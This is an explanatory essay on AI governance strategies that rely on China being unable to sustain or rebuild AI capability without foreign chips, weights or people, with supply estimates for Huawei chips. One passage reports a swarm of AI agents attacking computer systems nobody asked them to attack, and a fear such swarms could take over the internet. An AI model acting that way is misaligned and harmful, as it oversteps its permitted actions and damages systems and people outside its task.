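# AI governance strategies that assume a rival cannot sustain or rebuild its capability alone

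## What does it mean for a strategy to depend on a rival's fragility?

AI governance is the effort to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence through laws, agreements between states, and the policies of AI companies. Part of the field deals with systems that may soon outperform people at most intellectual work. As in arms control, if one country slows down to be careful, its rival may not. Some proposals try to solve this problem by holding the rival back. They work only if losing foreign chips, models, secrets or people makes the rival fall behind and stay behind for long enough. In most current proposals, the leader is the United States and the rival is China.

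Dario Amodei sets out such a plan in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, considers a general halt to AI development hopeless because authoritarian states would carry on if the democracies stopped. He proposes instead that democratic countries refuse to supply autocracies with chips or the equipment for making them. He expects this to slow the autocracies' progress towards powerful AI by a few years, giving the democracies time to build it more carefully and still get there first. The plan depends on that delay, because without it the democracies would gain no extra time.

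In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of serious failure if developers used it for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) summed up the plan's diplomatic side as coordination with China on safety and "holding the line on export controls". The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026) stated the plan's condition, that the United States can slow down only as far as China won't catch up. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published on the blog Noahpinion, similarly recommends extending the American lead over China, partly to buy time for managing risks.

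Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models, in practice specialised chips in data centres. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model without having paid to train it. An export control is a rule that forbids the supply of goods, technology or services to foreign parties, or requires a licence for it. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities. Amodei's plan uses chip controls to deny a rival compute, but these controls alone do not prevent theft of weights or distillation. For that reason, Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can close most of the gap by copying.

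### Load-bearing and vulnerable assumptions

RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for finding sentences of this kind in a plan. The method grew out of work for the US Army on doctrine for up to thirty years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as a claim about the future on which an organisation's present operations or plans rest, and calls it important if negating it would force significant changes in those plans. Dewar's 2002 book of the same title replaced "important" with "load-bearing", which is the better word because the test has little to do with importance in the ordinary sense.

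Two of the Army's own assumptions show the difference. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside the forces of other nations, and had spent a great deal of money and energy preparing to do so. This assumption was not load-bearing, because if it were false, the Army would fight alone on some occasion but its operations would stay the same. The Army also assumed that American long-range weapons would be militarily effective. Dewar and colleagues find that if this were false, the whole concept would be "seriously undermined".

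An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it false within the planning horizon, the furthest date that the planners consider. Dewar and colleagues point out that without a horizon every assumption is vulnerable, because almost anything can change given unlimited time. The event does not have to be likely. They warn planners against underestimating how quickly change *can* happen, as opposed to how quickly it will.

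By this test, Amodei's plan depends on China's fragility. If China could reach powerful AI about as soon without foreign chips or chipmaking tools as with them, refusing to sell them would gain the democracies no time. Any months the democracies spent on being careful would come out of whatever lead they already had, and they would have to race, bargain, or find another way to slow China.

Another assumption in the same essay matters to only one part of its plan. Amodei thinks that AI more capable than any person may be only one or two years away, but adds that refusing to sell chips would be right even if the wait were substantially longer. The ban on sales therefore doesn't depend on the short timeline. The buffer does, because Amodei also concedes that China will build its own chips on longer timescales.

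In a similar case in 1987, RAND analysts applying the method to a proposed military doctrine found an unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. Dewar calls the assumption reasonable at the time, though not certain to hold. After the analysts identified it, the drafters revised the doctrine to address openly the need to keep the lead. The assumption later became more secure. Calling an assumption vulnerable therefore does not mean predicting that it will fail, and a planner who acts on the warning has not wasted the effort if the assumption holds.

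The full method has five steps:

1. Identify the load-bearing assumptions.
2. Find which of them are vulnerable.
3. Define signposts, the observable events or thresholds that show an assumption becoming less or more safe.
4. Define shaping actions, which help to keep an assumption true.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

### Versions of the fragility assumption

The fragility assumption is the belief that a rival cannot sustain a capability, or rebuild it after a loss, without outside support. Outside support means whatever the rival gets from sources it does not control: chips, parts, tools, rented computing, model outputs, secrets, people or money. The definition combines claims, some of which can be true while others are false.

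A rival cannot *sustain* a capability alone if it needs continuing supplies from others. Chips wear out, chipmaking machines need servicing, and a developer that learns from a stronger foreign model needs fresh outputs as that model improves. A rival cannot *rebuild* a capability alone if, after a loss such as the sabotage of a data centre or the departure of key staff, it could not restore the capability with what remains. A country might run imported machines for years on its own and still be unable to replace them if they were destroyed in a fire.

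Claims that a rival "cannot" do something also tend to leave out a qualifier. Often they mean that the rival cannot do it in time, or cannot do it at the needed scale, as when a factory can make thousands of chips but the task requires millions. Amodei's plan needs only the claim about time. China could recover completely within fifteen years without undermining the plan, provided that the democracies had built powerful AI safely by then.

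The relevant capability also needs to be defined. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, divides the race into compute, models, and applications. A country may be weak at one of these levels and strong at another.

China seems to be in that position. Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, cites an analysis of production plans in which the Chinese firm Huawei makes just 4% as much total computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Judged by scale, China is about as fragile as a serious competitor could be. But it looks sturdy when judged by lag, the time between a leading model reaching some level of ability and a rival model reaching it, because Anthropic puts the best American models only "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones.

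A rival may look more self-sufficient than it is. Anthropic attributes the short lag between Chinese and American models to talented researchers, loopholes in the export controls and large-scale distillation of American models. The last two are forms of outside support, so the short lag doesn't show that China could keep up without them. Anthropic also campaigns for stricter controls, and its explanation supports that position. The Huawei figure is more direct evidence of what would happen after a cut-off because it concerns what a Chinese company can make, but it leaves out China's other chip designers.

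Which of a rival's weaknesses matters depends on what the planner fears. Parrack estimates the American advantage in compute at about nine to one, and argues that even if Chinese models drew level, the United States could still run some nine times as much AI across its economy and armed forces. That argument depends on China being unable to match American scale, and it holds even if Chinese models are only a short time behind. It is less reassuring to a planner who fears the first model able to break into critical infrastructure, because a state that has the weights may need only a modest number of chips to do harm with such a model.

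### Delay and permanent denial

A claim that controls will delay a rival implies a time limit, even if nobody states it. A claim that controls will permanently deny the rival a capability has no such limit, and by the RAND rule about horizons it is always vulnerable. Amodei claims only delay, and says in a footnote that nothing beyond "a few years" is possible. Another footnote says that China will need "many years" to develop its own chip industry. Both can be true, because a country might build powerful AI before its chip industry matures, but anyone planning to use the buffer would want to know which figure to plan around.

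The requirement is simple to write down. Let *L* be the lead that the leader already has, *D* the further delay that denial imposes on the rival, and *C* the time that the leader gives up for the sake of care. If the rival keeps going at full speed, the leader arrives first only if

*C* < *L* + *D*.

Suppose that "several months" means six, and that the leader wants eighteen months for alignment, the midpoint of Amodei's year or two. Then *D* must exceed twelve months, and by some margin for a comfortable win. Anthropic estimates that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation might produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. That is the right order of magnitude, but it is the company's own estimate for policies it favors.

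*D* must be measured in months of AI progress. This is easy to get wrong, because delaying a rival's chipmaking by some number of years does not delay its models by as many. Parrack credits the United States with a multiyear lead in compute but a lead of only a few months in research and development, so a large advantage in compute has so far produced only a small one in research and development.

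Anthropic argues that compute enables experiments that yield better algorithms, and that AI models increasingly carry out the research themselves, so an advantage in compute compounds into a "durable lead in AI itself". On this view, a few years of delay at the right moment could be nearly as valuable as permanent denial. The argument is strong if the leader can keep its results secret. But if China can obtain weights or algorithmic secrets, it gets the compounded gains too, and Parrack thinks leading laboratories are not on course to secure themselves against a state.

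### Dependence and irreplaceability

Chinese developers depend on foreign chips today, but this does not show that they could not replace them. Analysts can observe much of this dependence in purchases, smuggling cases and executives' complaints. They cannot observe whether developers could replace the chips until the supply stops.

Confusing a preference for foreign technology with a need for it probably leads to more mistakes than confusing delay with denial. A company that can buy a good foreign chip will usually do so, even if a worse domestic one would be adequate, so its preference can look like a need. While trade continues, evidence of dependence accumulates, but evidence about substitutes remains thin because few buyers have had a reason to try them. A cut-off then changes the conditions behind that evidence, because domestic producers gain customers they could not have won before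 and governments provide funding.

Numbers can make it harder to notice that an assumption is being treated as a fact. Dewar and colleagues give the example "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks", which looks like a fact but is a judgement, since somebody inferred it from indirect measurements. The statement that China cannot manufacture high-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory beside the processor in most leading AI chips) at scale is also a judgement, and people often repeat it without a date. After enough repetition it no longer feels like an assumption. RAND's page on *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making.

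Anthropic's paper offers evidence about both dependence and replacement. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". This is good evidence that Chinese companies depend on the chips, but weak evidence about whether they could replace them. Anthropic also notes that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 programme and a national chip investment fund years before the American controls, and that Chinese chipmakers still cannot match the foreign leaders in quantity or quality. Long effort without success is much better evidence that the chips can't be replaced than any volume of imports. Even so, part of that effort took place while Chinese developers could buy the best chips abroad, which may have weakened demand for domestic ones. But the cloud executive denied that imports of American chips would slow the push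 for self-sufficiency. If that is right, a cut-off would add less urgency to the push than opponents of the controls suppose.

A rival can also do without a part by finding another way to get what the part provided. A laboratory short of chips may rent computing power in another country, distil a foreign model or obtain its weights. Even if no Chinese chip can stand in for Nvidia's, therefore, China might still be able to get the models by a route that the strategy does not close.

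## Which AI strategies make this assumption, and how much delay does each need?

Six AI governance strategies each rely on a different version of the fragility assumption. Applying RAND's test for a load-bearing assumption to them means supposing that the rival is resilient, so that it can continue or recover about as fast without outside support as with it. A strategy collapses if it would then fail in its main purpose, weakens if it would achieve that purpose only partly or for a shorter time, and survives if little would change.

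| Strategy | What the rival must be unable to do | For how long | If the rival is resilient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a lead through chip controls and spend part of it on safety | Build comparable AI without foreign chips, tools or models | One to two years | Collapses, except for short pauses |
| Keep dangerous AI from terrorists and pariah states | Make advanced chips or train a leading model (the terrorists and pariah states, not China) | Indefinitely | Survives a resilient China that polices its own exports |
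| Sell chips only to states that accept oversight | Make advanced chips or do without them | Decades | Weakens, because the resilient state can stay outside |
| Deter dangerous projects by threatening sabotage | Rebuild quickly after an attack | Longer than the attacker needs to strike again | Collapses |
| Secure weights and license access to models | Train an equally good model unaided | Until the secret model is out of date | Weakens |
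| Restrict the movement of researchers | Train or recruit replacements | Years | Collapses |

### Keeping a lead and spending part of it

Amodei's plan has become more detailed since January. In September he proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside each leading AI company with roughly the access of an employee, agreeing on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He had come to see this as urgent because AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and because a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He worried that in six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet.

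Much of the time for this has to come from chip controls. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in the same essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. With fewer chips, Chinese developers would train weaker models and run fewer experiments, so American companies could slow down for alignment work without losing the lead.

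Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. This ranks chips above the other factors Washington can control, but leaves open how far China could get through factors outside Washington's control. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Anthropic was also warning that Chinese competitors were closing the gap quickly through unauthorised distillation.

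In November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit is a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer may not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Pacing the frontier has no fixed duration. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on the proposals, explains that Amodei had considered capping the compute that companies spend on capabilities research, but now prefers to block models that reach certain capability thresholds until safety and security have caught up. Nobody can say in advance how long that will take, or therefore how much of a lead it would use up.

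In Mowshowitz's summary (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026), Amodei's brief answer to worries about China is that the United States has other ways to restrain it and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also backs three bills in Congress to tighten the chip controls.

If China proves resilient, the risk assessments, audits and evaluators are still feasible because they take little time, and Anthropic has committed itself to embedded evaluators whatever its competitors do. A waiting period is still feasible if the existing lead covers it. But the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September is far longer than a lead of several months, and only successful denial could make up the difference.

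Successful denial could also provoke China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that Beijing might respond to an overwhelming American lead by acting while it still can. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to human-level AI might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable. The better the controls work, the stronger this objection becomes. Planners who are sure that China is fragile should therefore also consider how it would react to learning this.

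### Keeping AI from terrorists and pariah states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) combines deterrence between great powers, competition in AI and chipmaking, and nonproliferation. Its nonproliferation policy, like Amodei's, includes export controls on chips, but it targets "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. The paper argues that governments could limit the spread of dangerous AI by controlling chips, just as they limited the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling uranium, a scarce material.

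The policy has three parts. Governments would track where advanced chips are, with the help of location features in the chips, and stop smugglers from delivering them to rogue actors. Developers would protect the weights of their most advanced models from theft. AI companies would also build in safeguards that detect and block malicious requests, much as DNA synthesis companies screen orders for known pathogens.

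The fragility assumption is about as safe as it can be for a terrorist group, which cannot build a chip factory. The assumption that could fail is that everyone able to make the necessary chips and models will keep them from rogue actors. The group only needs a model good enough to help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid, and it can download one if a developer somewhere publishes the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that open-weight models add to the danger.

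China's resilience matters to this policy only indirectly. If China made its own advanced chips, it would be a second source for smugglers, and American export rules would not apply there. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to cooperate because every state has an interest in limiting what terrorists can do with AI. If Beijing shares that interest and acts on it, a self-sufficient China need not be worse for the policy than a dependent one, but otherwise the policy would be much weaker.

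### Trading chips for compliance

Suppliers can also use chips as a reward. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, borrows the design from nuclear energy, where the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects facilities and the Non-Proliferation Treaty limits who may have weapons. An International AI Agency would check whether each state regulates its most advanced AI developers properly, and under a Secure Chips Agreement, only states that passed could import state-of-the-art chips. Belfield would start with a unique identifier for each chip and a registry of owners, then add random audits and hardware security features. The last step would connect this system to the agency's monitoring. Governments could apply the same rule to companies within their borders, so that developers who refused oversight could not accumulate enough chips for a very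 large training run.

The scheme depends on an unusually concentrated industry. Belfield finds that each good controlled by the main nuclear suppliers' group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. The scheme also depends on AI development needing enormous amounts of compute. Belfield says it would be much less attractive if more compute stopped producing better models, if developers struggled to get enough electricity in one place, if algorithms improved a great deal, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

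A state that can make its own advanced chips has another way to avoid the agreement, because it can still accept inspection to buy foreign chips but no longer has to. The agreement would still work for most states, which have no prospect of making such chips. One rival that can make them therefore weakens the agreement, but if that rival is China, the agreement loses its leverage over the state whose participation matters most after that of the United States.

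This bargain has an advantage over a ban, because a state that can buy the best chips by complying has less reason to pay for worse ones made at home. Selling the chips is what RAND calls a shaping action, since it helps keep the buyer dependent. This works only while the buyer trusts the suppliers not to cut it off over an unrelated dispute. After years of export controls, China has little reason to trust them, and a prudent government would keep funding its own chipmakers even while complying.

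The buyers' dependence on foreign chips must also outlast the building of such institutions, which Belfield expects may take years or decades. If China completed its own chip industry in fifteen years, that would be too late to hurt Amodei's plan, but a Secure Chips Agreement might have only just begun to work properly by then.

### Sabotage, secrecy and skilled people

The deterrence part of *Superintelligence Strategy* concerns the great powers themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one state tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, by cyberattack or if necessary by striking data centres. Fear of sabotage should therefore deter every state from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and think it already describes the situation because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

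The threat deters only if sabotage delays the victim for a long time. If a state could restore a damaged project in three weeks from spare chips and backup copies of its work, a determined government could tolerate the attacks unless the attacker could find and hit the restored project within about three weeks each time. The strategy also depends on American projects being fragile as well as Chinese ones, since each side has to believe that the other could stop it. Amodei's plan, by contrast, would benefit if the United States were resilient and China were not.

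Secrecy, by contrast, aims to preserve an existing lead. If a rival cannot steal a model or learn from its outputs, it has to train an equal model itself. Developers can protect their weights and refuse to serve certain customers, and governments can require licences for access. Chhabra told the Senate that in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies anywhere in the world from using its models if owners based in restricted regions such as China held a majority stake. Protecting weights is harder. Belfield cites a RAND scale of five security levels. A company at the third level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but it would need stronger security to stop a leading state. Belfield reports that no AI company had reached the third level in 2024.

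Securing model weights can delay a rival by at most the time it would need to reach the same capability unaided. If Chinese developers could do that in four months, perfect security would delay them by four months. The strategy is therefore weaker against a rival that can advance quickly on its own, though the same security would keep the weights from criminals, who could not train such a model at all.

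Governments could also stop researchers from taking their skills to a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend a friendlier policy, making it easier for AI scientists to immigrate. Both policies can leave the rival short of skilled people. But restricting movement achieves nothing if the rival can train enough researchers at home, and it annoys the researchers. A country that attracts foreign scientists gains their work even if the rival can replace them.

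### How much time is left over

A strategy that spends a lead needs a margin, which is the delay it obtains minus the delay it requires. With *L*, *D* and *C* again standing for the existing lead, the delay from denial and the time given up, the margin is

*M* = *L* + *D* − *C*.

If a leader stops all progress for 60 or 90 days while its rival continues as before, its lead shrinks by roughly two or three months. With *D* at zero for now, the leader has only its existing lead to rely on. Leads of four and eight months would both fit a lag of "at least several months". One pause would cut the four-month lead to one or two months and the eight-month lead to five or six, so the leader would still be ahead in either case.

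If the leader pauses again with each new generation of models, the costs add up. The table gives the margin in months.

| Starting lead and length of each pause | After 1 pause | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months, 60 days | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| 4 months, 90 days | 1 | −2 | −5 | −8 |
| 8 months, 60 days | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 months, 90 days | 5 | 2 | −1 | −4 |

A lead of eight months is long enough for two 90-day pauses but not a third. To keep pausing indefinitely, the leader would have to use denial to set the rival back another three months in every generation, which is much harder than doing so once.

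The rival may not continue as before, however. Let *g* be the ground that it gains in each pause, measured in months, and *n* the number of pauses. Then

*M* = *L* + *D* − *n* × *g*.

The table assumes that *g* equals the length of the pause. If Chinese developers sped up and gained four months during each 90-day pause, one pause would erase a four-month lead and two would erase an eight-month lead.

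AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil, and worse models and algorithms to steal. If that slowed them by one month in each 90-day pause, *g* would fall to two, and the 90-day rows of the table would become the same as the 60-day rows. A rival that relied only on copying might catch up during a pause, but it could not get ahead, because it would have no stronger model to copy. The fragility assumption therefore affects both how much time denial adds and how much of the lead a pause uses up.

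Amodei's waiting period is milder than a complete stop, because the developer can keep doing research with its older models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates its effect using a forecasting model built by the non-profit AI Futures Project. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

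A four-month lead would barely cover the waiting period. If Chinese developers kept to their own schedule, the leader would be two months ahead when AI research became fully automatic, and between half a month ahead and one month behind when AI could do nearly all white-collar work. An eight-month lead would cover the period comfortably, leaving the leader six months ahead at the first milestone and three to four and a half months ahead at the second.

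The steps Anthropic has taken by itself slow it down much less. It is trying a 14-day waiting period, which Lifland expects would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it in place throughout. In the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay in starting a large training run, with research continuing, sets dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Because these delays are short, they hardly endanger the lead, but they also provide little extra time for safety work.

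The arithmetic also leaves out foreign competitors, which the waiting period doesn't bind. If the developer sells access to a new model during the 90 days, a Chinese laboratory could distil it and immediately use what it learned in its own research, while the developer still had to wait. A spy might copy even an unreleased model from the servers that store it. The rule would therefore work best alongside tight security and restrictions on access.

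The year or two that Amodei originally wanted requires a much longer lead. Anthropic thinks stricter policies might produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, which could fall short of what he wanted by up to 12 months or exceed it by up to 12. At the midpoints, the two are equal. Without stricter policies, a four-month lead would fall short by 8 to 20 months, and an eight-month lead by 4 to 16.

Other researchers think that even two years would be far too little. Lifland believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal from the same group to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. If it would otherwise arrive in 2030, a two-year lead would cover a fifth of that delay.

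The assumption that China cannot sustain or rebuild its AI capability alone decides the outcome if developers need a year or two for alignment, which is the figure in the most prominent plan. If they need only a few months, the existing lead may cover that, and the assumption hardly matters. If they need a decade, no plausible lead is long enough, and China would catch up first even if it had great difficulty rebuilding alone.

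### Strategies that ask less of the assumption

If two countries slow down together, neither loses ground, so *g* in the formula falls to zero and the leader can pause for as long as both keep the agreement. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. The United States would resume development only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing, while working to slow China down. That fallback depends almost as much as Amodei's plan does on China being unable to sustain or rebuild its capability alone.

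Amodei has not ruled out a joint pause. In November he called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable". A week later, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026), he said he would support a verifiable global freeze that included China. IFP, an American think tank, recommends a more modest start, in which the United States uses its official AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them.

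A verified agreement still needs some of the assumption, most obviously because of secret projects. Each side must trust that the other could not get dangerously far in a hidden data centre before inspectors found it and there was time to respond. The largest training runs would be hard to hide because of their size. Belfield projects that by 2030 such a run could need tens of millions of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. But with better algorithms, a smaller and less visible site would be enough. Resilience also makes even an honest country harder to check, because if it makes its own chips, inspectors cannot compare what they find with a foreign supplier's sales records.

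The signatories could deny chips to states that refuse to sign. This would probably work against most countries, since so few can make advanced chips. If China refuses, the signatories face the same problem as Amodei's strategy.

The assumption can also affect whether a rival signs an agreement. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that a longer American lead would increase American leverage in negotiations. That holds if China would sign because it expects to lose a race, but it would feel much less pressure if it were confident of keeping up. If Beijing fears what uncontrolled AI could do to China, it has a reason to sign however strong its chip industry is. Pressing for denial while asking for cooperation could also backfire. China's commerce ministry rejected Amodei's September essay, and the headline of Stan's report says the ministry called the plan a Cold War script.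 Still, the two policies are at least partly compatible. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents while keeping its export controls.

Of these strategies, better defences against misuse depend least on a rival being weak. The same set of recommendations treats society's ability to withstand and recover from AI-driven disruption as a separate area of policy, and the measures in it help no matter who builds the dangerous model. Screening DNA orders makes it harder to obtain a pathogen, whether the design came from an American model or a Chinese one. But when a new model turns out to be good at finding software flaws, maintainers still need time to fix them before attackers have an equally capable model. Four months may be long enough to patch a widely used program, but it is not long enough to replace a power grid's control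 systems.

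## Can a country cut off from advanced chips make its own?

China already makes AI chips, so the open questions are how many it makes, how good they are, and how much of each chip still comes from abroad. If Chinese factories could replace the missing imports within a few months, Amodei's plan would gain little time. Most of the evidence concerns Huawei, the telecoms company that has become China's leading designer of AI chips.

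### The parts of an AI chip

An AI chip does its arithmetic on a logic die, a rectangle of silicon no bigger than about 850 square millimetres. Companies such as Nvidia and Huawei design the circuits. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, prints many copies of the circuits on a wafer and cuts it into dies. Nvidia's foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, while Huawei increasingly depends on SMIC, China's leading foundry. Foundries label each generation of their process in nanometres (nm), and a lower number means smaller transistors, so more fit on a die.

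Lithography, the printing of those circuits with light, is the hardest step to copy. In *The Lithography Loophole*, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the two kinds of machine that matter. In an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine, a laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of tin a second to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and mirrors direct the light onto the wafer. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines. Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light. The best of these, called immersion machines, sharpen the image with a layer of water between the lens and the wafer.

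A foundry without EUV can still print fine features by multi-patterning, or exposing the same layer two, three or four times. Each extra exposure takes machine time and is another chance to spoil the wafer. SMIC's 5 nm process, which uses multi-patterning, costs an estimated 40–50% more than TSMC's, and its yield (the share of dies that work) may be as low as 20%.

The logic die also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because ordinary memory cannot deliver data fast enough. A packaging company mounts the logic die and stacks of HBM on a silicon base containing thousands of tiny wires.

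Software divides the work within each chip and among the thousands of chips used to train a large model. Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia chips.

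The controls block these steps unevenly. ASML confirmed to Reuters for *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) that it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, and the Dutch government has banned such exports since 2019. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Japan and the Netherlands informally agreed to join in January 2023, but the Dutch did not require export licenses for some advanced immersion machines until September 2024. Chinese chipmakers used those two years to stock up. In December 2024 the United States also restricted HBM and software that helps DUV machines do multi-patterning.

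Export controls leave chip packaging mostly unrestricted. According to Epoch's survey of die-stacking tools, the controls do not cover the machines that align and bond dies, although they do cover most of the tools for filling the vertical copper connections. Export controls also cannot stop Huawei from writing its own software.

### Huawei's production in 2026

Epoch estimated Huawei's chip output by counting memory, which it considers the scarcest part. It worked out how much memory Huawei could get from each source, matched each kind to the chip that can use it, and divided by the amount each chip needs. It then converted the chips into H100-equivalents, each equal to the rated performance of one Nvidia H100, which first shipped in 2022.

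The median estimate is 1.5 million Huawei chips in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei therefore makes about a quarter as many. The gap in computing power is much wider, because Huawei's chips add up to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million:

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%.

The average Huawei chip is equivalent to about 0.6 of an H100, and the average Nvidia chip to about 3.9. Huawei's share is at most 6%, even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals.

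Epoch estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's AI compute production, which implies a national total of 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or just under 5% of Nvidia's output. The American total is larger than Nvidia's output, since companies such as Google also design their own AI chips.

Rated output is also only a rough guide to what a chip can do. Weak software reduces the performance of Huawei's chips in practice, but they do better than their ratings suggest on work that depends on moving data quickly, such as generating a model's answers word by word. Huawei's 950DT, for example, has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100 but roughly the same memory bandwidth.

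Epoch splits the 1.5 million by source of memory, which shows how much of the output still depends on foreign parts. The last column of the table is a further calculation that counts each chip in Huawei's new 950 series as half an H100 and assigns the remaining compute to the older 910C.

| Memory | Huawei chip | Units | Share of units | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 50% | 380,000 |
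| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 16% | 120,000 |
| Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 29% | 340,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 5% | 40,000 |

The third of the chips that use foreign memory supply about 43% of the compute. The older 910C supplies so much of it because its two logic dies are far larger than those of the 950, which Huawei probably shrank so that SMIC could make them with fewer defects. Without any foreign memory, Huawei's output would have been roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents, about 2% of Nvidia's. Chips with Chinese HBM alone come to about half a percent of Nvidia's output.

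The stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will soon run out. Chinese firms bought about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks before the controls took effect, and Epoch assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or about 166 million gigabytes. The chips that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 122 million gigabytes, allowing for packaging losses. The remaining 45 million or so were enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch adds another 150,000 because memory smuggled in 2025 spared part of the stockpile.

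This estimate is sensitive to the 80% figure. If Huawei had received 70% of the stacks, the leftover stock would have been enough for only about 150,000 chips. The smuggling estimate is even less certain. Epoch inferred it from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls the result speculative.

A teardown of Huawei's 910C found logic dies from TSMC as well as Korean memory. Epoch reports that Huawei got around export controls in 2024 by buying roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. According to the American Enterprise Institute, most of the 800,000 AI chips that Huawei shipped in 2025 used dies from stockpiled TSMC wafers. Therefore, the sharp rise in Huawei's output up to 2025 is poor evidence that China can make advanced chips alone. The 2026 figures are better evidence because the 950 series relies much more on China's SMIC.

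### Why more memory would not be enough

China's main hope for replacing the stockpile is CXMT, its largest memory manufacturer. A smaller firm, XMC, makes about a tenth as much HBM in Epoch's model. At the end of 2025 CXMT was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM. Epoch uses forecasts of 30,000 a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. It also assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% to 65% as other Chinese chip designers compete for it.

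On those assumptions, Chinese HBM alone would let Huawei make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028. That is slightly more than it makes in 2026 with foreign memory and slower substitutes included, so two years of rapid growth in Chinese HBM production would mostly just replace those other sources. Nvidia's output would rise to nearly 100 million. The same effect probably explains why Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's halves between 2026 and 2027 in the analysis that Anthropic cites.

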